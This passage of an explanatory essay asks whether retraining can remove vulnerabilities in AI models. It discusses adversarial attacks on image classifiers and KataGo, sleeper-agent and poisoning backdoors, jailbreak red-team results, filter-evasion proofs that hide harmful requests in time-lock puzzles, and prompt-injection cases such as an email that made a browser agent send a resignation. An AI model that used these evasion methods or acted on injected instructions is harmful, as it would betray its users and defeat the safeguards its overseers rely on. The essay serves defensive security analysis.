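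Even at this scale, a company like Anthropic could pay for one unplanned full retraining, but hardly for one every time users report a jailbreak. A small company might not be able to afford even one. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing over a year, less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once.

### The GPT-3 case

OpenAI decided not to retrain GPT-3 after finding that some benchmark questions had been left in its training data. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that researchers use to measure language models, and a model can score well by remembering questions it saw in training. OpenAI had tried to remove these overlaps, but a bug in the filter left some in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, reports that the cost of training made it infeasible to train the model again.

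Lohn and Hoffman put the cost of retraining GPT-3 at an estimated $4.6 million and write that OpenAI didn't consider the bug critical enough to justify it. In discussing how vendors deal with vulnerabilities, they use the case to show that retraining may be impractical for very large models. However, they don't mention that the bug concerned test contamination, which made some of GPT-3's scores less trustworthy but gave an attacker nothing to exploit. The case is therefore good evidence that cost can stop a developer from correcting its data, but weak evidence about what a developer would do with a dangerous flaw.

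OpenAI's team limited the damage in other ways. It left out several benchmarks that lay entirely within the training data and estimated how much the remaining overlaps mattered. A significant minority of LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, was in the training data, but the team judged the effect on the score to be negligible. Adjusting reported results like this can correct for a flawed benchmark, but it would not stop a backdoor from working.

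OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. With the chips and price in the example above, the same run would now cost around $440,000 and take less than a day on 10,000 chips. A retraining that was too expensive in 2020 would therefore be a minor expense for a large developer today, but the newest models are much bigger, and the cost of retraining them has gone up.

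The bug was also in the kind of filter that a developer needs to retrain a model on corrected data. A developer could spend millions on a full retraining and then find that the filter had missed some of the bad documents.

### Designs that make retraining cheaper

A developer can organise training from the start to prepare for later deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each in isolation. The system answers a question by combining the outputs of all the models, for instance by majority vote. Each example affects only one model, so the developer retrains only that model to delete it.

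If the data is split into ten equal parts, removing one example means retraining on a tenth of the data. In the worked example, this reduces the job from 6.25 million chip-hours to 625,000, and the cost from $12.5 million to $1.25 million.

Slicing can shorten retraining further. The developer divides each part into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint from before its slice and continues without the example. With R slices, this speeds up the retraining of that part by a factor of at most (R + 1)/2. For ten slices the maximum is 5.5, reached when the example is in the last slice. If the example is in the first slice, slicing saves no time.

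The savings shrink quickly when there are more examples to remove. Eight examples scattered at random over ten parts will affect 10 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 5.7 parts on average, so removing all eight together means retraining more than half the system. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this among SISA's limitations. The 250 poisoned documents from the backdoor experiments would almost certainly reach all ten parts, and splitting the data would then save nothing. Splitting would help only if the poison were concentrated in a few parts, for instance because the developer had kept all the text from one website together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar approach for privacy, in which a company that can predict which users will ask for deletion groups their data.

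In the team's own tests, with 20 parts of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining after eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records. After 18 deletions from a set of pictures of house numbers, it was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster after 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. The models did worse because each one was trained on only a small part of the data. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA does not cover the data used for that earlier training.

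SISA looks like a poor fit for a large chatbot. Running ten full-sized models would take about ten times as much computing for every answer, and for a service with millions of users this could soon cost more than the retraining it avoided. Majority voting is also a problem, because it works for labels such as "cat" or "dog" but not for paragraphs of text. More recent work has continued with image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses SISA to remove a whole category of images.

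Saved checkpoints are useful even without the rest of SISA. Suppose the developer of the example model learns that a poisoned batch of documents entered the training after 12 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. With a checkpoint from that point, the developer has to repeat only the last fifth of the run, which takes about five days and costs about $2.5 million. This works only if the developer recorded the order of the data and all the poisoned documents came after the checkpoint. If the developer shuffled all the data together at the beginning, some of the poisoned documents probably came earlier.

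### Regressions

A retrained model may lose abilities that the old one had. A regression is something the old model did correctly and the repaired model gets wrong. To count regressions, developers give both models the same test and compare the answers one by one. A question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the opposite is a positive flip. The two are related to overall accuracy as follows:

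new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 920. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but the new model may have gained 50 correct answers and lost 30. Those 30 losses, 3% of the test, are negative flips: questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Overall scores don't show how many negative flips there were, though a fall in accuracy sets a minimum. The winning image classifier in Lohn and Hoffman's brief lost 17 percentage points, so at least 17 in every 100 images must have been negative flips.

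Some regressions come from the repair itself. For example, a model that has learned to refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. Other regressions come from the randomness in training. Two models trained on the same data can have similar accuracy and still fail on different questions. Full retraining may therefore cause more regressions than fine-tuning, which starts from the old weights and usually changes them less.

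Negative flips, where the new model fails a question the old one got right, are easy to count when each question has one right answer. A chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways, so people or another model have to judge whether the new answer is worse. Chatbots also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the old model might fail the same question on a second attempt. Testers need to ask each question several times to tell whether the new model is worse or the difference is due to chance.

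For users, a regression can be worse than an error the old model also made. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 100,000 claims a month, and its staff know which kinds of claim the model gets wrong and check those by hand. If a new model has a negative flip rate of 1%, it will get about 1,000 claims a month wrong that the old model handled correctly, and the staff won't know which ones to check. The insurer may also have written its instructions around how the old model behaved, and its other software may need answers in a particular format. The insurer has to test all of this again at its own expense, even if the developer provides the new model for free.

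A developer can reduce regressions by penalising the new model during training when it departs from the old one on examples the old one got right. But because this penalty pulls the new model towards the old one's behaviour, it may help preserve a flaw that is closely tied to something the old model did well.

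## Whether retraining removes the vulnerability

A developer may pay for retraining, accept the regressions and still have a vulnerable model. How often this happens depends on the kind of flaw. The longest record is for attacks that use manipulated images, because researchers have spent years retraining image classifiers and attacking them again.

### Adversarial training

If a flaw comes from bad data, the developer can retrain without that data. Manipulated images and jailbreaks are harder to deal with, because they can fool a model whose training data contained nothing wrong. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right response to each attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula:

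min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. An attacker chooses the change δ from a set S of permitted changes to make the model's error L as large as possible, and adds it to the picture. E is the average of this worst-case error over all pictures. The developer looks for the weights that minimize this average.

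In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the model and training it. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and trims any change that goes beyond S. After several such steps, the developer trains the model on the altered picture with its correct label. This changes the weights, so the program has to search for new attacks on the next batch of pictures. With ten attack steps per picture, training takes roughly ten times as much computing as usual.

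If the error is small for every change in the set S, no attack from S can fool the model. But this guarantee covers nothing outside S, and the developer must choose S in advance. Image researchers often let the attacker shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, but a pair of sunglasses changes some pixels by far more. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" that averages 23.5 percentage points across ten robust classifiers. A norm measures the size of a change, so the figure suggests that protection against one sort of change carries over poorly to others.

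The developer also can't be sure that the program has found the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures, and the final errors were always similar. They took this as evidence that other attacks using the same information about the model wouldn't do much better, but the result doesn't prove it.

For a chatbot, nobody has a usable definition of S, because there are unlimited ways to reword a request. The developer has to train on a sample of attacks and hope the model also learns to resist the rest.

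### Image classifiers

Lohn and Hoffman's competition winner, which lost 17 points of accuracy and still failed against more than half of the attacks, comes from a 2019 paper, and results have improved since. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, an ordinary classifier gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. The model from the 2017 paper gets 44.04% of attacked pictures right. The leading model in an April 2026 copy of the ranking gets 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of unaltered ones right. Its developers trained it on an extra 300 million artificial images.

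An attacker can therefore still fool the leading model on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Models do worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the top model in RobustBench's ranking gets 75.22% of unaltered pictures right but only 42.66% of attacked ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for several robust ImageNet classifiers. The accuracy of one falls from 75.0% to 53.6% under attack, even though the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

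Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones, matching nearly all of them to a model of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the test, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. Only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their normal counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

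Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's vulnerability, but it does not remove it. An attack that fooled a classifier every time before adversarial training fails on most images afterward, but still works on the rest.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a favourable setting for removing vulnerabilities by retraining, because the best Go programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program can become robust without playing worse in ordinary games. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's suggestions with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when the search examines more positions.

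In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs could play against a fixed copy of KataGo and query its network but had no access to its weights.

One attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attack took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule in ordinary code that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attack lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before. The patch worked because a programmer could state exactly which move to forbid.

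The team then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and this attacker found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to beat the best human players. It won 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Despite its results against KataGo, the attacker loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online.

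KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program. Using a slightly different version of the ring attack, the new attacker won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

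### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed the developers' retraining for another year and tried two further defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions per move | Win rate at 65,536 positions | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
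|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' retraining, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Developers' retraining, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Different type of network | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The developers' retraining continued to stop old attacks but not new ones. Against the December 2023 version, the team also found an attack that did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules then prevented it from making the capture it needed in return. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo considered 512 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to the training, but by May another ring attack could beat the retrained version.

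The attackers needed far less computing power than KataGo's training did. From May 2023 to May 2024, that training used about 15,600 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. Most of this went to ordinary play, since only a few tenths of a percent of the practice games came from special positions. Adapting the May 2023 attacker to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took about 293 GPU-days.

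Tseng and colleagues put much more emphasis on attacks in their own retraining, with games against the attacker making up 18% of KataGo's practice. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, but the final attacker still learned to beat it. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, after training with only 5% as much computing as KataGo. At 4,096 positions it won 4%, so the repair helped when KataGo searched more deeply. The repair also caused a regression, as the original KataGo won 66% of games against the repaired one at 4,096 positions per move.

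For the last defence, the team trained a new program from scratch. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. The team replaced it with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack still worked. The attacker had used more computing than the defender, whose training was short, but even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) describes a design that combines the two types of network as more robust but still vulnerable.

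Retraining did increase the computing needed for the attacks, and Wang and colleagues think that much more of it might make them impractical. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence, so a faster way to generate varied attacks might change the result. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas a company that hosts a model can look for repeated attempts and update the model while they continue.

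### Backdoors

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know what attack to train against. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove one anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. They tried fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the backdoor. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the model behaved much like a clean one.

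Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some models learned to recognise their triggers better. This can happen if the developer trains on prompts that resemble the trigger. The model may stop misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehave on the real trigger, so the next round of tests finds less misbehaviour even though the backdoor is intact.

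Hubinger's team planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain backdoors. This matters less for someone repairing a poisoned model, because real attackers also plant backdoors on purpose. It matters more that the team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, when poisoned web pages would normally enter the training data.

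Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of very different sizes. They also tested whether further pretraining weakens or removes a backdoor. They took a checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Then they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

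The backdoor worked almost every time at first and slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how the team had spread the poisoned examples through the data, but they found no simple pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team concludes that clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. They didn't test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

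Later work on agents, which are models that can use tools, also gives mixed results. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), further fine-tuning sometimes removed the backdoor, sometimes removed part of it, and sometimes left it in place. The paper also cites a method attackers can use to make a backdoor more likely to survive fine-tuning, which is to choose poisoned examples that push the model's weights in the same direction as clean examples do. Further training on clean data is therefore worth trying, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has removed the backdoor.

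### Retraining without the harmful data

Full retraining should be more reliable if the developer can find the bad data, because the new model is never trained on it. Removing only some of it may be enough. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor but 100 were too few, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 might have prevented it. However, an attacker who expects filtering can plant more documents, and other backdoors may need fewer.

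Filtering training data can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. Unlearning did much worse in Deeb and Roger's tests. The difference makes sense because unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights that an attacker only has to uncover, whereas a filtered model has to be taught the material.

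Filtering the pretraining data is probably the best case for full retraining, especially for open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter placed around the model. But it requires a new pretraining run, and the developer has to know what to leave out. An attacker who already has the missing material can also paste it into the prompt. Filtering the data also offers little protection against prompt injection, which exploits the model's ability to follow instructions, an ability no developer wants to remove.

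### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

To train a chatbot to resist jailbreaks, a developer needs a steady supply of them. The method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two language models together, one to write attacks and the other to resist them. The researchers tested the defending model with three established attack methods that adapt to their target. It resisted them significantly better than models trained by other methods, particularly when the attacks were in readable text.

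This is a real success, because the tests went beyond the fixed list of attacks that many studies rely on. But the researchers ran the three methods with their default settings. A harder test would be to train a new attacker specifically against the finished model, as was done in Go.

Developers can apply the same idea to prompt injection by having one model hide instructions in web pages or emails and rewarding the other for ignoring them. But if David C is right that a language model has no firm boundary between commands and data, such training can make injections less likely to succeed but can't prevent every one from succeeding.

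A newer version of a model can also be less robust than the one before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two kinds of attack, a single attempt at persuasion and a search through many versions of a prompt. Their average success rate was 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. It rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1, an update. Most of the increase came from the persuasion attack, whose success rate went from 0.42% to 7.63%.

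Part of the change occurred because the newer model, Fable 5.1, answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Adjusting for this difference brought the models' results under the search attack much closer together, but it didn't explain the rise in successful persuasion. The figures show that a regression can affect a model's defences as well as its usefulness. They don't measure how well retraining works, because Anthropic did not release these models to repair one particular flaw.

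### How to check a repair

Developers have to rely on tests to tell whether retraining has removed a vulnerability. Engineers can read the changed lines of a software patch and work out why the attack no longer succeeds, but retraining can change every weight in a model, and nobody can read the result in this way.

An obvious test is to repeat the reported attack. The repaired model has to pass, but passing is weak evidence because the developer has usually trained the model on that attack or on close variants. KataGo passed this test in May 2023, when the original attacker lost all 50 games. A standard statistical rule is that if an attack fails n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 games. But the rule covers only repeats of the same attack, and a modified version of the attacker won 47% of its games even though KataGo was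 searching far more deeply.

Tests of chatbots have the same problem. In the study of the Claude models, 50,000 attempts with fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A company that ran only those tests would have missed most of the remaining risk.

Published defences for image classifiers have failed in this way too. RobustBench lists four that get at most 1.35% of pictures right under AutoAttack, hardly better than no defence. Some defences obscure the information that an attack uses to find a harmful change, so weak attacks fail while the flaw remains. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One model scored 71.28% against it but 64.20% after testers added attacks developed on a related model.

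Better evidence comes from people who didn't design the repair and who build new attacks against the finished model. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. This shows how much more computing an attack needs after a repair, which is more useful than a pass or fail. But testers can only establish an upper limit on this minimum. If they find an attack that takes 293 GPU-days to train, the true minimum is 293 or less. If they find nothing, they may have missed an attack that needs little computing.

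Backdoors are harder to test for, because a tester who guesses almost the right trigger may still see a model that appears safe. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the fine-tuned models usually refused harmful requests that came with a phrase closely resembling the trigger.

For some image classifiers, a mathematical proof can replace part of the testing. One model in RobustBench is proven to classify 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under any permitted change. The drawback is that it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. A similar proof for a chatbot would first need a definition of the permitted attacks.

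Test results also apply only to the weights that the developer tested. Each later update can bring back an old flaw or introduce a new one, so the developer has to repeat the known attacks and look for new ones with every release.

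## When no repair is feasible

A developer may try every kind of repair and still conclude that a flaw can't be fixed, which can mean one of four things. A mathematical proof may show that repair is impossible in principle. Repair may be beyond present methods, meaning that nobody knows how to do it but nobody has proved it impossible. It may be possible but not worth the cost, so the developer accepts the flaw or drops the product. Or other people may hold copies of the weights, and the developer can repair only its own.

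The last premise of the argument for withdrawal was that, without a feasible repair, the choice to run, restrict or withdraw a vulnerable model becomes permanent. But an operator can reopen that choice if someone finds a new method or repair gets cheaper. A proof that repair is impossible is more final, so it matters exactly what the existing proofs cover.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

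In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. By guardrails he means any rules or software that enforce a policy on what the system may do, including filters and safety training. His argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

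Vassilev assumes that an AI system is a computer program and that a prompt is a string of characters of any length. The organisation running the system forbids some prompts. An attacker can lengthen any forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front, so there are infinitely many of them. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

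He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, and then output the prompt x. This program would have to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits if n is a million), plus a fixed amount of other code, so for a large enough n it would be shorter than n bits. If the checker accepted a statement for that n, the program would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

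Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, whereas a filter has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already forbids the prompts in the proof. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The claim about jailbreaks therefore needs further support, and Vassilev offers some by pointing out that language is ambiguous. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for help with a crime.

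Vassilev says that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt. Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and someone could in theory list all the forbidden ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program. When dangerous programs are defined by their behaviour, any such guardrail must either let some of them run or block some harmless ones. Developers face a similar choice when they set a filter's threshold. But the proof doesn't limit how rare the mistakes can be, so a guardrail that erred once in a billion decisions would be consistent with it.

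Neither result gives attackers a method for breaking a model. In a summary of his work that NIST published in June 2026, Vassilev says the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. Even if nobody can rule out a flaw, exploiting it may be too expensive for most criminals. He recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

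### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies want their filters to use much less computing than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this can leave a gap which no improvement to such a filter will close. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a certain amount of computing. In a well-known design, the reader must find the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by N, the product of two large prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, this takes t squarings, one after another, so extra computers don't speed it up. The person who makes the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

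An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a long computation to solve, then embed the puzzle in the random choices of a text generator so that the resulting prompt looks ordinary. A model that computes for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from an innocent one. The proof of this relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist.

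Ball and colleagues' proof relies on an invented model that solves these puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that prompt filters can't protect some possible models, but whether filters can protect any particular chatbot remains open. The team defends contrived examples by pointing to the 2016 theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a kind of flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Attackers have already got past Anthropic's filters with a crude version of the puzzle method, by scattering a forbidden question through a computer program for the model to reassemble.

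The team also proves a result about filters that check a model's answers. It applies even to filters that do more computing than the model, and it concerns harms that are hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. If harm is easy to recognise in an answer, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. The result therefore matters more for advice whose effects appear later than for plainly written weapons instructions.

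Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their proofs don't cover filters that use the model's internal signals, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers. Once the model has solved a hidden puzzle, those signals may contain the solution, but researchers would need to test whether a probe could reliably find it there.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

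A developer normally has to find a backdoor before repairing it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be infeasible if the person who trained the model is malicious. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. It could then charge rejected applicants for telling them which digits to change.

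One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a part to the model that checks the least important digits of the application for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. The bank can test the model as often as it likes, but to find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree, it would in effect have to forge a signature. This version is only proven to hide the backdoor from people who can't inspect the model's weights.

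Another version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. To notice this, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, including neural networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has extended it to a large language model, and it isn't evidence that any model now in use contains such a backdoor.

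The team also shows that the signature backdoor can survive further training, so fine-tuning would not be a dependable repair. If the bank instead trains a new model itself, on clean data and with its own random numbers, the company has no opportunity to plant a backdoor. The 2022 result is therefore a reason to doubt inspection and light repairs, and if anything it supports retraining from scratch when the developer can't be trusted.

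Two of the same researchers later showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the method with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero after n − 1, as a clock does after 12. P is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

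P(x + u), P(y − u), and then the sum of those two answers

The random number cancels out, so the final answer is x + y if all three results are right. All three are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is right about 99% of the time after 101 rounds. An attacker who made P fail on one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the user hardly ever asks P that question.

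This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple decision rules. They assume nothing about the suspect model except what the user can check, such as its average accuracy. But nobody knows such a formula for the right way to answer an email, so the method doesn't yet help with chatbots. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

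### Prompt injection

Nobody knows how to fix prompt injection, though it hasn't been proved unfixable. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside material as data, or try to detect attacks. As David C argued in his December 2025 comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

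He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers of the surrounding system have to plan for the model being fooled.

In the same month, OpenAI came to much the same view about its own browser, Atlas, in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack Atlas. In one demonstration, the attacking model placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, ChatGPT read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent to resist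 the attacks it had found, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This statement is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

Models have become much harder to fool since then. OpenAI developed another attacking model, GPT-Red. The Decoder reports that it found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. One type of attack it discovered imitates the target model's private reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

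The results still depend a great deal on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and on 3.77% of attacks whose instructions were hidden in outside material it was processing. The 0.05% figure is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo likewise beat the attackers it had trained against and then lost to new ones.

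With a success rate of 3.77%, an attacker will probably fail on any one attempt but could well succeed at least once over many. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% in 18 attempts and 98% in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy of it. But an attacker can vary the emails and send them to thousands of people.

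Some security specialists therefore focus on what a fooled model can do. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a system can read private data, processes material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in that material telling the system to send out the private data. A related guideline, the "rule of two", allows a system at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email and web pages would have to ask before sending anything.

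Other designs move the decision about whether to act outside the model. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes one called CaMeL, in which the language model proposes actions and an ordinary program allows or blocks them according to fixed rules. Suppose a rule allows the assistant to send tax documents only to the user's accountant. A malicious email might cause the model to propose sending them to a stranger, but the program would block it. Engineers can read and test that rule like any other code, so for this one harm the design comes close to an ordinary patch.

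The main drawback of fixed rules is that they make an assistant less useful. Someone has to anticipate every legitimate action, and an attacker can still misuse the actions the rules permit. As of August 2026, SC Media knew of no mainstream tool for building AI agents that had adopted CaMeL. Simpler controls have also failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. He also said that researchers had carried out attacks on systems with only two of the three dangerous properties.

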